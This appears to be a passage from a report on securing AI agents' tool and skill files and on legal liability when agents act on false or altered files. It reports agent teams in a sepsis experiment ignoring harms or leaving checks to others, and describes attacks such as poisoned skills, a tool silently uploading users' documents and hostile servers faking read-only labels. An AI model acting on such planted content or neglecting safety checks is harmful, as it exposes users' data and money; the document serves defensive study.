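A client can pin a tool to its approved version by computing a digest of the name, description and input schema, then rejecting any version whose digest differs. Pinning blocks changes made after approval, even by someone who has the publisher's real signing key. A firm that pinned the fake Paperclip skills in early July, before the attacker added the harmful setup guide, would have kept the harmless version.

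But pinning also blocks corrections. In variant B, a client with a pinned copy keeps using the wrong rate until somebody approves the corrected version. Every update takes staff time, and a firm that puts off the work ends up with old rates.

A pin also can't keep a remote server's behaviour from changing. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI locks an app's list of tools when the developer submits the app, but calls still go to the developer's live server.

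A deployer can also restrict its agents to an approved list of publishers, servers or tools. Such a list would have kept out postmark-mcp if the person compiling the list knew which server was really Postmark's. Somebody has to vet each entry, and employees who need an unlisted tool have to wait for approval.

An approved list fails if it relies on details that the sender can make up. MCP servers report their own names and versions. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't verify these details and that developers should not use them for security decisions. A list based on addresses or keys is safer. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a working system in which the client admits a server only if it has a signed clearance, and then allows only the tools listed for that server. The system does not yet have a way to revoke a clearance.

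### Renewed consent when a tool changes

A client that stores the approved description of a tool can show the user any later change and wait for a new decision. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, ordinary clients miss such changes because they typically don't fetch and compare the full definition before each call, and nothing prompts them to ask for approval again if the name and version number stay the same. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool still labelled version 1.0 starts searching the user's documents for financial terms and uploading the files it finds.

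The comparison can also happen outside the client. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between agents and tool servers and raises an alert when a tool's schema differs from a stored copy.

Asking users to renew their consent takes up their attention. Most of the changes Kraishan found in the registry were rewritten descriptions, so many of the requests would probably be about harmless changes. Users who approve nearly every ordinary permission request would probably approve most of these too. The design of the request can make this worse. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline, two of the clients they tested, had to scroll sideways in the approval window to see complete values. A client could request consent only for changes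 that matter more, such as a new address or a new input, and show only the words that differ.

### Limits on what a file can cause

When the client passes the file to the model, it can label the text as reference material and tell the model to ignore any commands in it. This takes almost no effort and keeps the model from following some hidden instructions, but it isn't reliable because the model processes the label and the file as one text. Microsoft advises users of its code editor, VS Code, to treat content from the web as data, but the editor's security guide also notes that instructions to a model are not an enforcement boundary.

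This approach doesn't suit context packages, because people install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. It doesn't help with a wrong duty rate either. The rate is data, so a model that obeys the label perfectly will still use it.

Limits on the agent's actions are more dependable because ordinary software enforces them. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends network controls or sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment, for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together allow data theft:

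- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

A client could track these during a session. For example, after the freight firm's agent had read an outside bundle, the client could block outgoing email or ask a person first. This would make the agent less useful, since some of the blocked messages would be legitimate.

These restrictions would not prevent the loss in the customs case, because paying duty is the agent's job. The firm would have to limit the payments themselves. A cap on the size of each declaration might not work, because forty declarations of $50,000, each underpaying by $2,000, would still underpay by $80,000 in total.

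A better rule would hold any declaration whose rate differs from the one the firm last used for the same goods. If the firm paid 6.5% last month and the bundle now gives 2.5%, the client would hold the first of the forty declarations in both variant A and variant B. The rule would not help with goods the firm had never declared, and it would raise a false alarm whenever the government changed a duty.

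### What MCP requires of clients

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for 30 March 2027. The current version keeps the rule against relying on annotations from untrusted servers. One such annotation, `readOnlyHint`, marks a tool as making no changes. A hostile server could attach it to a tool that deletes files to try to get the client to skip its confirmation prompt.

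Each client decides which servers to trust. According to the March post by Model Context Protocol, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. If a user installs a look-alike server by mistake, these clients trust it too, and the rule gives no protection.

A server sends more than annotations. The overview of the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) states the principle broadly enough to cover descriptions of a tool's behaviour. But a client that distrusts a description still has to give it to the model, which needs it to decide when to use the tool.

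Most of the other protections are recommendations. Model Context Protocol says clients should:

- ask the user to confirm sensitive operations
- show the user a tool's inputs before sending them
- validate a tool's results before passing them to the model
- keep a log of tool use

Servers may change their list of tools. They should notify clients that have asked to be told, and since July each list has also carried a freshness time, according to the Model Context Protocol change log (2026). A value of 300,000 milliseconds, for example, lets the client reuse the list for five minutes. Both features help a client fetch the latest list, but neither requires it to compare the new descriptions with the old ones or to ask the user again.

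*MCP-38* (2026), a March catalogue of threats to MCP systems, observes that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool hasn't changed since it was approved. The rules for tools in the July version of the specification don't add one. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* concludes that the July version moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

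### What three clients do

Of three major clients, ChatGPT has the strictest documented treatment of changed tools. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when a company's administrator approves a server, ChatGPT stores a frozen copy of its tools and their inputs. Later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews them. ChatGPT highlights the differences and leaves new actions switched off by default. This combines pinning with renewed consent, which comes from an administrator rather than an employee in the middle of a task.

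Nobody tells the administrator when a server has changed. If the new version is incompatible with the frozen copy, calls can fail, and the error message doesn't suggest an update.

Claude Code's checks focus on when a server first appears. Programming projects often include a settings file that lists MCP servers, and Anthropic says these servers need the user's approval. The settings file in a project copied from a stranger can't grant that approval. Companies can also give employees a fixed set of servers, or limit their choices with lists of allowed and forbidden servers, according to Anthropic.

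Once a user trusts a project in VS Code, the MCP servers in its settings can start without a separate prompt, so VS Code advises people to inspect those settings first. This reduces interruptions, but a user who only wants to edit the code may also be allowing its servers to run. For individual tool calls, users can approve a single use or give broader approval, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. One setting removes confirmation prompts in every project.

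The sandbox for Copilot, the coding agent in VS Code, allows outgoing network connections by default. A user who turns on the sandbox to contain an unfamiliar script may therefore also need to restrict network access to keep the script from sending data out.

Huang and colleagues tested seven clients in November 2025, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Five did not scan tool descriptions for suspicious content before giving them to the model. The products have changed in the year since the test, so the count may no longer hold.

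### Whether models notice a doubtful source

If a client passes a bundle's header to the model without applying its own rules, the model has to weigh the publisher's name and the list of reviewers itself. Experiments suggest that models respond to such information, but not reliably enough to protect a payment.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting statements from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. An attacker could exploit the first result by typing an official-sounding publisher into a header, and the second by publishing the same false duty rate in several bundles.

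Labels that show where information came from have had small and uneven effects on accuracy. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, discusses an experiment with Astute RAG, a system that keeps retrieved documents separate from what the model recalls from training. With the labels, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points on the Natural Questions question set and fell by 0.7 points on TriviaQA. The overall gain was 0.6 points.

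Asking a model to judge its sources first helped even less in a preliminary test. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, scored 85.03 on a truthfulness test when it rewrote its answers using retrieved documents, and 85.19 when a model first assessed how trustworthy the documents were.

An agent also needs a second source to notice a contradiction. The same review describes research in which models readily accepted a coherent false account when it was the only outside account they received. The freight firm's agent is in this position if it reads nothing but one bundle.

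A deployer could test its own agent before relying on it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives models from four families conflicting estimates in a simulated group conversation, varying how one source presents its figure and how many others agree with it. It measures the model's reliance on that source as:

(model's answer − average of the other sources) ÷ (that source's figure − average of the other sources)

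Suppose the other sources give a duty of 6.5%, a planted bundle gives 2.5% and the agent answers 3.5%. The result is (3.5 − 6.5) ÷ (2.5 − 6.5), or 0.75, so the agent moved three quarters of the way towards the false figure. The law sets the duty rate, so any result above zero is an error, although a compromise between estimates is sensible in many fields.

Even high sensitivity to sources would not ensure that an agent judges evidence correctly. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which tests models on fictional conflicts of evidence, warns that sensitivity to source cues does not measure factual correctness and that misleading descriptions of sources could steer a model's judgement.

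None of these experiments involved agents spending money based on a signed or unsigned bundle, and the newest models may do better. Still, a deployer can avoid much of the uncertainty by using ordinary software for the simple decisions. A client can discard a file that is past its `stale_after` date before it reaches the model, and a short program can compare two duty rates without the publisher's name affecting the result.

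### Teams of agents

Larger deployers may divide the work among several agents, with one reading the rates, another calculating the duty and a third filing the declaration. This could create more chances to spot an error, but each agent may also leave the checking to the others.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of the second effect. In its main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The experiment compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models and typically about 30 runs for each combination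 of model and set-up.

The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

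Transcripts of the sepsis runs showed that teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to someone else. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but fell to about 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap in the news task.

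Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught to 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points.

These agents were building software, not checking files from strangers, and all of them ran on Anthropic's models. The conflict between safety and cost was also much sharper than in a routine check of a duty rate. The result doesn't show how often a team would miss a false bundle, but it does give a deployer a reason to make one agent responsible for checking where incoming files come from and to let it stop a declaration. That agent could still misjudge a source, so it would need the results of the signature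 and digest checks as well as the file's text.

### How much a deployer can reasonably check

Many software companies leave the final judgement to the deployer. OpenAI, for example, tells its business customers that they are responsible for verifying that a server is safe and appropriate before making it available to employees.

Only the deployer knows the stakes. The association that publishes a duty rate can't know how much money will depend on it, and a registry's operator can't know what else an agent can do. The same bundle is more dangerous to an agent that can send email and make payments than to one that can only answer questions. The deployer can reduce the stakes by giving the agent fewer powers.

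But a small freight firm with no programmers can't tell what a skill's script does, even if it knows the stakes. A scanner may not solve this, because scanners raise many false alarms. It would also be wasteful for every small firm to repeat a review that one competent organisation could do once and share the results of.

Even when a firm can check a file, doing so may defeat the purpose of using it. The freight firm could look up every rate in the official tariff, but then it would hardly need the association's bundle.

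It would be sensible to divide the checks according to what each party knows. Signature checks, digest comparisons and alerts about changed tools work the same way for every user, so the companies that make clients can build them in and switch them on by default. The deployer can decide which payments need review, because that depends on its own business. The freight firm could look up a rate in the tariff when it first uses the rate and again whenever the rate changes. This would take a few minutes each time and would have caught the error before the firm paid.

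## Legal liability for false or altered files

If 10,000 firms use the association's bundle, 10,000 people may look up the same rate in the same tariff, although the association could look it up once for all of them. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi used comparisons like this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) to argue that a loss should normally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it prevents. American courts already had a similar test for negligence. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is at fault for skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

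### One publisher, one registry and 10,000 readers

Suppose all 10,000 firms get the bundle through one registry. In any year there is a 5% chance that the association publishes a wrong rate, and a separate 5% chance that an intruder alters the registry's copy. Either event costs five of the firms $80,000 each, or $400,000 in total, so the average loss from each kind of event is $20,000 a year. These figures and the costs below are invented.

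| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost per year | Average loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all rates with the tariff before publishing | Association | $1,000 | $18,000 from errors |
| Look up rates in the tariff | 10,000 readers at $20 each | $200,000 | At most $40,000 from errors and alterations |
| Compare the copy with the original | Registry | $1,500 | $10,000 from alterations |
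| Sign the bundle | Association | $500 | Nothing by itself |
| Check the signature | 10,000 readers at 20 cents each | $2,000 | Nothing by itself |
| Sign and check | Association and readers | $2,500 | $19,000 from alterations |

The association can prevent errors most cheaply, since spending $1,000 would avoid $18,000 in losses. But if readers bear those losses, the association has no financial reason to spend anything. Readers won't prevent the losses either, because an error costs the average reader only $2 a year and a lookup costs $20. If the association has to pay for its errors, it has a financial reason to spend the $1,000.

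Individual readers can differ greatly from the average. A firm that declares $2 million of bicycle frames could lose $80,000 on one wrong rate. Even if that rate has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the firm's average loss is $80, so it should spend the $20.

### Why one party can't bear the whole loss

Placing the whole loss from altered copies on one party works badly, because preventing it requires the association to sign the bundle and readers to check the signature. If the association had to compensate everyone for altered copies, it would sign, but readers sure of compensation would have no reason to spend 20 cents on the check. If readers bore the loss, they would spend 20 cents to avoid losing $2, but the association would have no reason to sign. In both cases, $20,000 a year is lost, almost all of which could be saved by spending $2,500.

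The economist John Prather Brown showed in 1973 that a negligence rule can get both sides to take care if careless victims can't recover damages. Under such a rule, the association is liable for altered copies only if it didn't sign, so it spends the $500. A reader who then skips the check bears its own loss, so each reader spends the 20 cents. The registry no longer needs to compare copies, because that would cost $1,500 and prevent at most $1,000 of average loss.

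In practice, the makers of client software would do nearly all of the $2,000 worth of work by building in the signature check. A liability rule written only for publishers and readers would leave out these software makers, who are best placed to make signatures useful.

The theory also holds only if courts can discover who skipped which precaution and the party at fault can pay. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks after browsers removed it, so a right to sue it would have been worth little to the people whose messages its false certificates exposed.

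### Disclaimers and careless statements

Publishers of open files usually try to avoid liability through their licences. The MIT licence, common for software, supplies the work "as is" and excludes claims in both contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs. The Apache 2.0 licence has a similar exclusion, except where the law requires otherwise, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. German law on standard terms generally prevents a business from excluding liability for its own gross negligence. A licence also binds only the people who accept it, so it doesn't stop a claim by a stranger whom an agent harms.

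When there is no contract, American courts are reluctant to hold careless publishers liable for financial losses. Under a widely followed rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can be liable for financial losses. They are liable only to a limited group of people whom they intended to guide, or whom they knew the recipient of the information would guide.

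New York courts have applied this kind of limit to news reports. In Jaillet v. Cashman, which reached the state's highest court in 1923, Dow Jones had wrongly reported over its stock ticker that the US Supreme Court had declared stock dividends taxable. An investor who traded on the report lost money and could not recover it. A New York City court reached the same result for an online service in Daniel v. Dow Jones (1987), even though the person who relied on the incomplete report was a paying subscriber.

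These cases weaken the freight firm's claim, because an open bundle of duty rates has as many potential readers as a news service. The claim would be stronger if the association had prepared the bundle for a few named members, knowing that they would use it to file declarations.

### Mushroom books and flight charts

Product liability is stricter because the maker of a defective product may owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. It therefore matters whether a file counts as a product.

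Discussions of liability for false information usually start with two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The court decided that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its authors are right. It worried that the opposite rule would discourage people from sharing ideas.

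In Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen (1981), the court treated a pilots' chart as a defective product. An airliner had crashed near Las Vegas in 1964, killing all 29 people on board. The chart showed the airport approach from above and from the side at very different scales, which a pilot could easily take to be the same. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), the court upheld Jeppesen's liability even though its chart had accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

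The Winter court distinguished the charts from the book by calling the charts highly technical tools, similar to a compass. It likened the book to one on how to use a compass, which it considered pure thought and expression. The court also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product.

A bundle of duty rates consists of statements in ordinary language, like the mushroom book, but people use it mechanically, as pilots use a chart. An agent may apply a rate without any of the judgement a pilot would bring. The comparison with charts seems stronger when the publisher offers the bundle specifically for agents to act on. It is unsettled whether American courts would accept the comparison.

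Even a favourable answer wouldn't get the firm its $80,000 back, because product liability in most US states covers injury to people and damage to other property, but not purely financial loss.

### Krone and the new European directive

In June 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union reached a result similar to Winter. An Austrian newspaper, the Kronen Zeitung, had published a herbal treatment for rheumatic pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant two to five minutes. A reader who left it on her ankle for about three hours suffered a toxic reaction and sued the publisher, Krone. The court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and had no connection with the paper as a physical object.

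The EU has since replaced the 1985 directive that the court was interpreting with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to a summary by the European Parliament, the new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same day as the deadline for member states to change their own laws. Older products stay under the old directive.

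Software now counts as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it as an online service. Because information is not a product, the rules don't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". A duty rate in a text file is therefore still outside the directive, as the horseradish advice was outside the old one.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But software isn't exempt just because it costs nothing. A company may be acting commercially if it gives away a program to promote its paid service, or if it takes personal data in exchange for the program and uses that data for purposes other than improving the software. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's code into a commercial product, the manufacturer can be liable for defects in the code, but the volunteer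 is not.

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally

If a faulty script in a commercial skill deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim under the directive for the cost of restoring them. The freight firm has no such claim if the script deletes its records. It also can't use the directive to recover overdue customs duty, because the directive doesn't cover pure economic loss.

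### Files that contain both text and scripts

Many agent files are hard to classify as either software or information, because context packages and OKF bundles can contain both.

| Content | Probable status under the directive, if supplied commercially |
|---|---|
| Duty rates in a text file | Information, so not a product |
| Script that the agent runs | Product, with some doubt about source code |
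| English instructions that the agent follows | Unsettled |
| Remote MCP server | Product |
| Rates that the agent's maker supplies as a live feed | Possibly part of the agent |

Scripts are a doubtful case because Python programs normally reach users as source code, which their computers run directly. The word "mere" probably limits the exclusion to code treated as text to be read. The European Parliament and Council explain that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a script that an agent runs can do so. If publishers could escape liability by distributing programs as source code, much ordinary software would fall outside the directive.

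English instructions are harder to classify. A publisher can argue that SKILL.md is a how-to guide, like the mushroom book. An injured person can reply that the agent carries out the text much as a computer carries out a program. The directive gives some support to the second argument, because it treats a digital file that controls a 3D printer or other machine tool as a product, unlike other digital files. But the rule covers only files for making physical objects, which could also imply that the legislators meant to exclude all other instruction files.

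A court could avoid classifying the whole package by asking which part caused the damage. A federal court in Florida took a similar approach in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. It allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, rather than ideas or expressions within it. Under this approach, a skill's publisher could be liable for a script that deletes the wrong folder, but not for a mistaken statement in an accompanying reference document. The approach works less well when the model misreads ambiguous English and then runs a faultless script with the wrong inputs.

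The maker of the agent may also be responsible for outside data. Under the directive, a product includes any digital service that it needs for one of its functions and that is within the manufacturer's control, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. A company that sold an AI customs agent with its own feed of duty rates would be in a similar position. A manufacturer does not gain this control merely by making it technically possible for users to add other people's files, or by recommending certain brands.

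A security weakness can make a product defective, and an outsider exploiting it doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The maker of a client that fails to compare digests, as in the Plugin4Shell flaw, could therefore be liable if a private person suffered damage that the directive covers. The company could not exclude this liability in its terms of use. A user who carelessly failed to install an available security update might get less compensation.

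### Registries

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. The protection normally continues even after the service receives a complaint. In Diep v. Apple (2024), a fake cryptocurrency wallet in Apple's App Store stole users' money, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims based on Apple's role as publisher of the app. A registry that hosted a malicious skill could make the same argument.

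The protection doesn't cover what a registry itself writes, such as a "safe" badge on a skill. Courts disagree about whether it covers automated recommendations. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit treated TikTok's algorithmic recommendation of a video as its own expression. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in M.P. v. Meta (2025), a case about Facebook's ranking of posts. Courts in different parts of the country could therefore reach different results about a trending list like the one that promoted the fake Paperclip skills.

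Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, notes that a March 2026 discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would change Section 230 and impose a duty of care on AI developers and deployers.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is exempt from liability for illegal content stored by a user if it doesn't know about the content and removes it promptly after finding out. A sufficiently clear notice can give the host that knowledge. The act doesn't require hosts to monitor everything they store, and a host doesn't lose the exemption just because it searches for illegal content voluntarily. A registry therefore has less reason to worry that scanning files will increase its legal risk.

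These rules deal much better with malware than with mistakes. A program that steals passwords is plainly illegal, so a registry has to act on a good report of one. Having a wrong duty rate online usually breaks no law, so the registry may not have to remove it when someone reports it.

Neither law clearly covers variant A, where an intruder alters the file on the registry's own system. The European exemption applies to information that a user provided, and the association did not provide the altered rate. In the US, the registry could argue that the false figure came from another person, the intruder. The freight firm could reply that it was suing over poor security, not publication.

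The EU's new product liability directive adds a narrow risk for marketplaces where consumers make contracts with traders. A platform can be liable for a defective product if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform, or a trader under its control, had supplied it. The platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU within one month of a request. The official MCP Registry sells nothing and tells users to assume minimal moderation, so it is unlikely to face such a claim.

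### Foundations and format maintainers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, has a special category for "open-source software stewards". A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures that the software remains viable. The Agentic AI Foundation, or the Linux Foundation company behind MCP, could qualify because of the protocol's software kits. The specification would not be enough on its own, because it is a document and the act covers products.

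Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They also have limited duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents. The article that creates these duties applies from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the rules. None of this gives a freight firm a right to compensation, but if a steward ignored its own security policy, a claimant could try to use that as evidence under national law.

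American courts have occasionally held standards bodies liable, most notably in cases about swimming pools. The National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, published minimum dimensions for pools with diving boards. In Meneely v. S.R. Smith (2000), a teenager broke his neck diving into a pool that met the standard. A Washington appeals court upheld the institute's liability because the institute had chosen to set safety standards and failed to act on studies showing that some divers were at risk. The Supreme Court of Alabama also recognised a duty of care in King v. National Spa and Pool Institute (1990). A New York court rejected one in Howard v. Poseidon Pools (1986) because the institute could not make manufacturers follow its standard.

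A format maintainer would rely on the New York decision, since the maintainer's recommendations aren't binding either. The Washington reasoning would be more dangerous for a maintainer that knew of repeated attacks through a feature and didn't change it. But the swimming-pool cases concerned severe physical injuries, and courts are much slower to recognise a duty to protect strangers from losing money.

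### Certifiers and trust services

Certifiers are in a different position because they make statements about a particular product or publisher. The leading European dispute concerns TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company that had certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

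National courts then reached different conclusions on different claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim in June 2017. In February 2020, it accepted in another case that patients could in principle sue the certifier, and sent that case back to a lower court. The Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

For agent files, the implant cases suggest that a certifier should say exactly what it has inspected and should act on warnings. A certifier that audited the association's procedures wouldn't have to check every duty rate, but it could not safely ignore an email reporting that several rates were wrong. A registry that awards badges also risks being sued. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes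 its seal of approval. Because ARD states that it "vouches for no one," it gives readers no assurance to sue over.

Europe has a stricter rule for organisations that vouch for identities. Under Article 13 of eIDAS, the regulation behind qualified certificates, a trust service provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the regulation must compensate people and companies for the damage this causes. The claimant must normally prove fault, but if the provider is qualified, the burden of proof is on the provider. Qualified providers must also have enough money or insurance to cover such claims. Providers can limit their liability by stating in advance what their service may be used for, as long as outsiders can recognise the limits.

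Unlike the product liability directive, this rule lets companies such as the freight firm claim, including for purely financial damage. If a qualified provider carelessly gave an impostor a certificate in the association's name and the impostor used it to sign a false bundle, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault.

eIDAS also gives legal force to a company's signature. If the association put a qualified electronic seal on the bundle, courts would presume that the data was intact and that it came from the association. The presumption wouldn't cover whether the rate was right, and an ordinary signature made with a key from the association's website wouldn't receive it.

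### Deployers

The deployer is usually the first party liable to outsiders. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its site, did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

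The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but many courts are likely to follow its reasoning because otherwise companies could avoid responsibility by automating their work. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law on electronic transactions with a comparable rule for contracts, which lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

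Customs law is stricter still. Under the EU's customs code, whoever lodges a declaration is responsible for its accuracy and owes the duty. In the US, the importer of record must use reasonable care. A negligent importer can owe a penalty of up to twice the unpaid duty, on top of the duty. If the freight firm was the importer of record, it could owe up to $160,000 on top of the missing $80,000. An importer that reports its mistake before it learns of an investigation can reduce the penalty to interest.

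An agent's use of a bundle is therefore no defence against the customs authority. It may affect whether the firm was negligent, and a record of signature checks and rate lookups would help show that the firm took care.

### Proposals for new law

Politicians in Europe and the United States want clearer rules for harm caused by AI agents, but most of their proposals concern AI developers rather than the publishers of files that agents read.

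The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but later withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents, and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain. For now, claims outside the product liability directive depend mainly on each member state's law.

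In October the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but experts doubted that existing American law covers rogue agents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2025 | Treat AI systems as products |
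| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Give AI companies a duty of care |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026 | Make operators and developers liable for agents' hacking |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Help third parties sue AI developers |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The 2025 bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines an AI system broadly, including computational methods that affect decisions. A complicated skill with scripts might meet this definition, but a table of duty rates almost certainly would not. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the September draft would also override state AI laws.

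*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would impose both civil and criminal liability. The bill could matter if a malicious skill turned a deployer's agent against somebody else's computers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would clarify developers' responsibility for harm caused by their agents.

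The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. They promise civil penalties and say that states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) include the rule on unintended actions in their comparison of recent bills, *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call the liability regime ambitious but note that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

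The SAFE AI Act would probably not help the freight firm. The firm deployed the agent itself, so it is not obviously a third party, and the agent did what the firm wanted but used a false figure. If the agent had read a malicious skill and then attacked somebody's computer, that person would have a much better claim. None of the five proposals had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce any that had not passed.

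The proposal closest to Calabresi's argument is a model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. It would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers responsible together and divide the cost according to each party's contribution to the harm. It would also void contracts that shift liability from the developer of an advanced model to other businesses. The bill concerns defects in AI models, but courts could divide losses from false files in the same way.

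### The customs case in court

The firm owes the missing $80,000 in both variants. Whether it can recover the money from anyone else depends on how the wrong rate got into the bundle and on contracts that the original example does not specify. The table covers the case in which the firm had no contract with the association or the registry.

| Possible defendant | Variant A: altered copy | Variant B: association's mistake |
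|---|---|---|
| Association | Probably not liable | US: probably not liable; EU: depends on the country |
| Registry | Unsettled | Probably not liable |
| Client developer | Depends on its contract with the firm | Probably not liable |
| Intruder | Liable, if anyone can find them | No intruder |

In variant A, the association published the right figure. The firm could argue that the association should have signed the bundle, but neither EU nor US law has a general rule that publishers must sign files. If the association did sign it, the firm's failure to check the signature would weaken its other claims.

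The registry is a more promising defendant because the alteration happened on its system. Even if the hosting laws don't protect the registry, the firm still needs a legal basis for recovering a purely financial loss. In many US states, the economic loss rule would block an ordinary negligence claim. German law also generally doesn't compensate such losses when they result from simple carelessness. The general fault rule in the French civil code doesn't exclude them, so the firm would have a reasonable chance in France if it could prove that the registry's security was careless.

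The client developer's liability depends on what it promised. If it sold the firm a product that was supposed to reject altered bundles and the check did not work, the firm could sue for breach of contract. The contract may limit damages to the price of the software, which could be far less than $80,000.

In variant B, an American court would probably treat an open bundle as information for the general public, as in the stock ticker case. The firm would also have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on the association for a figure set by law and available in the official tariff. A paying member who had been promised checked rates would have a much stronger claim.

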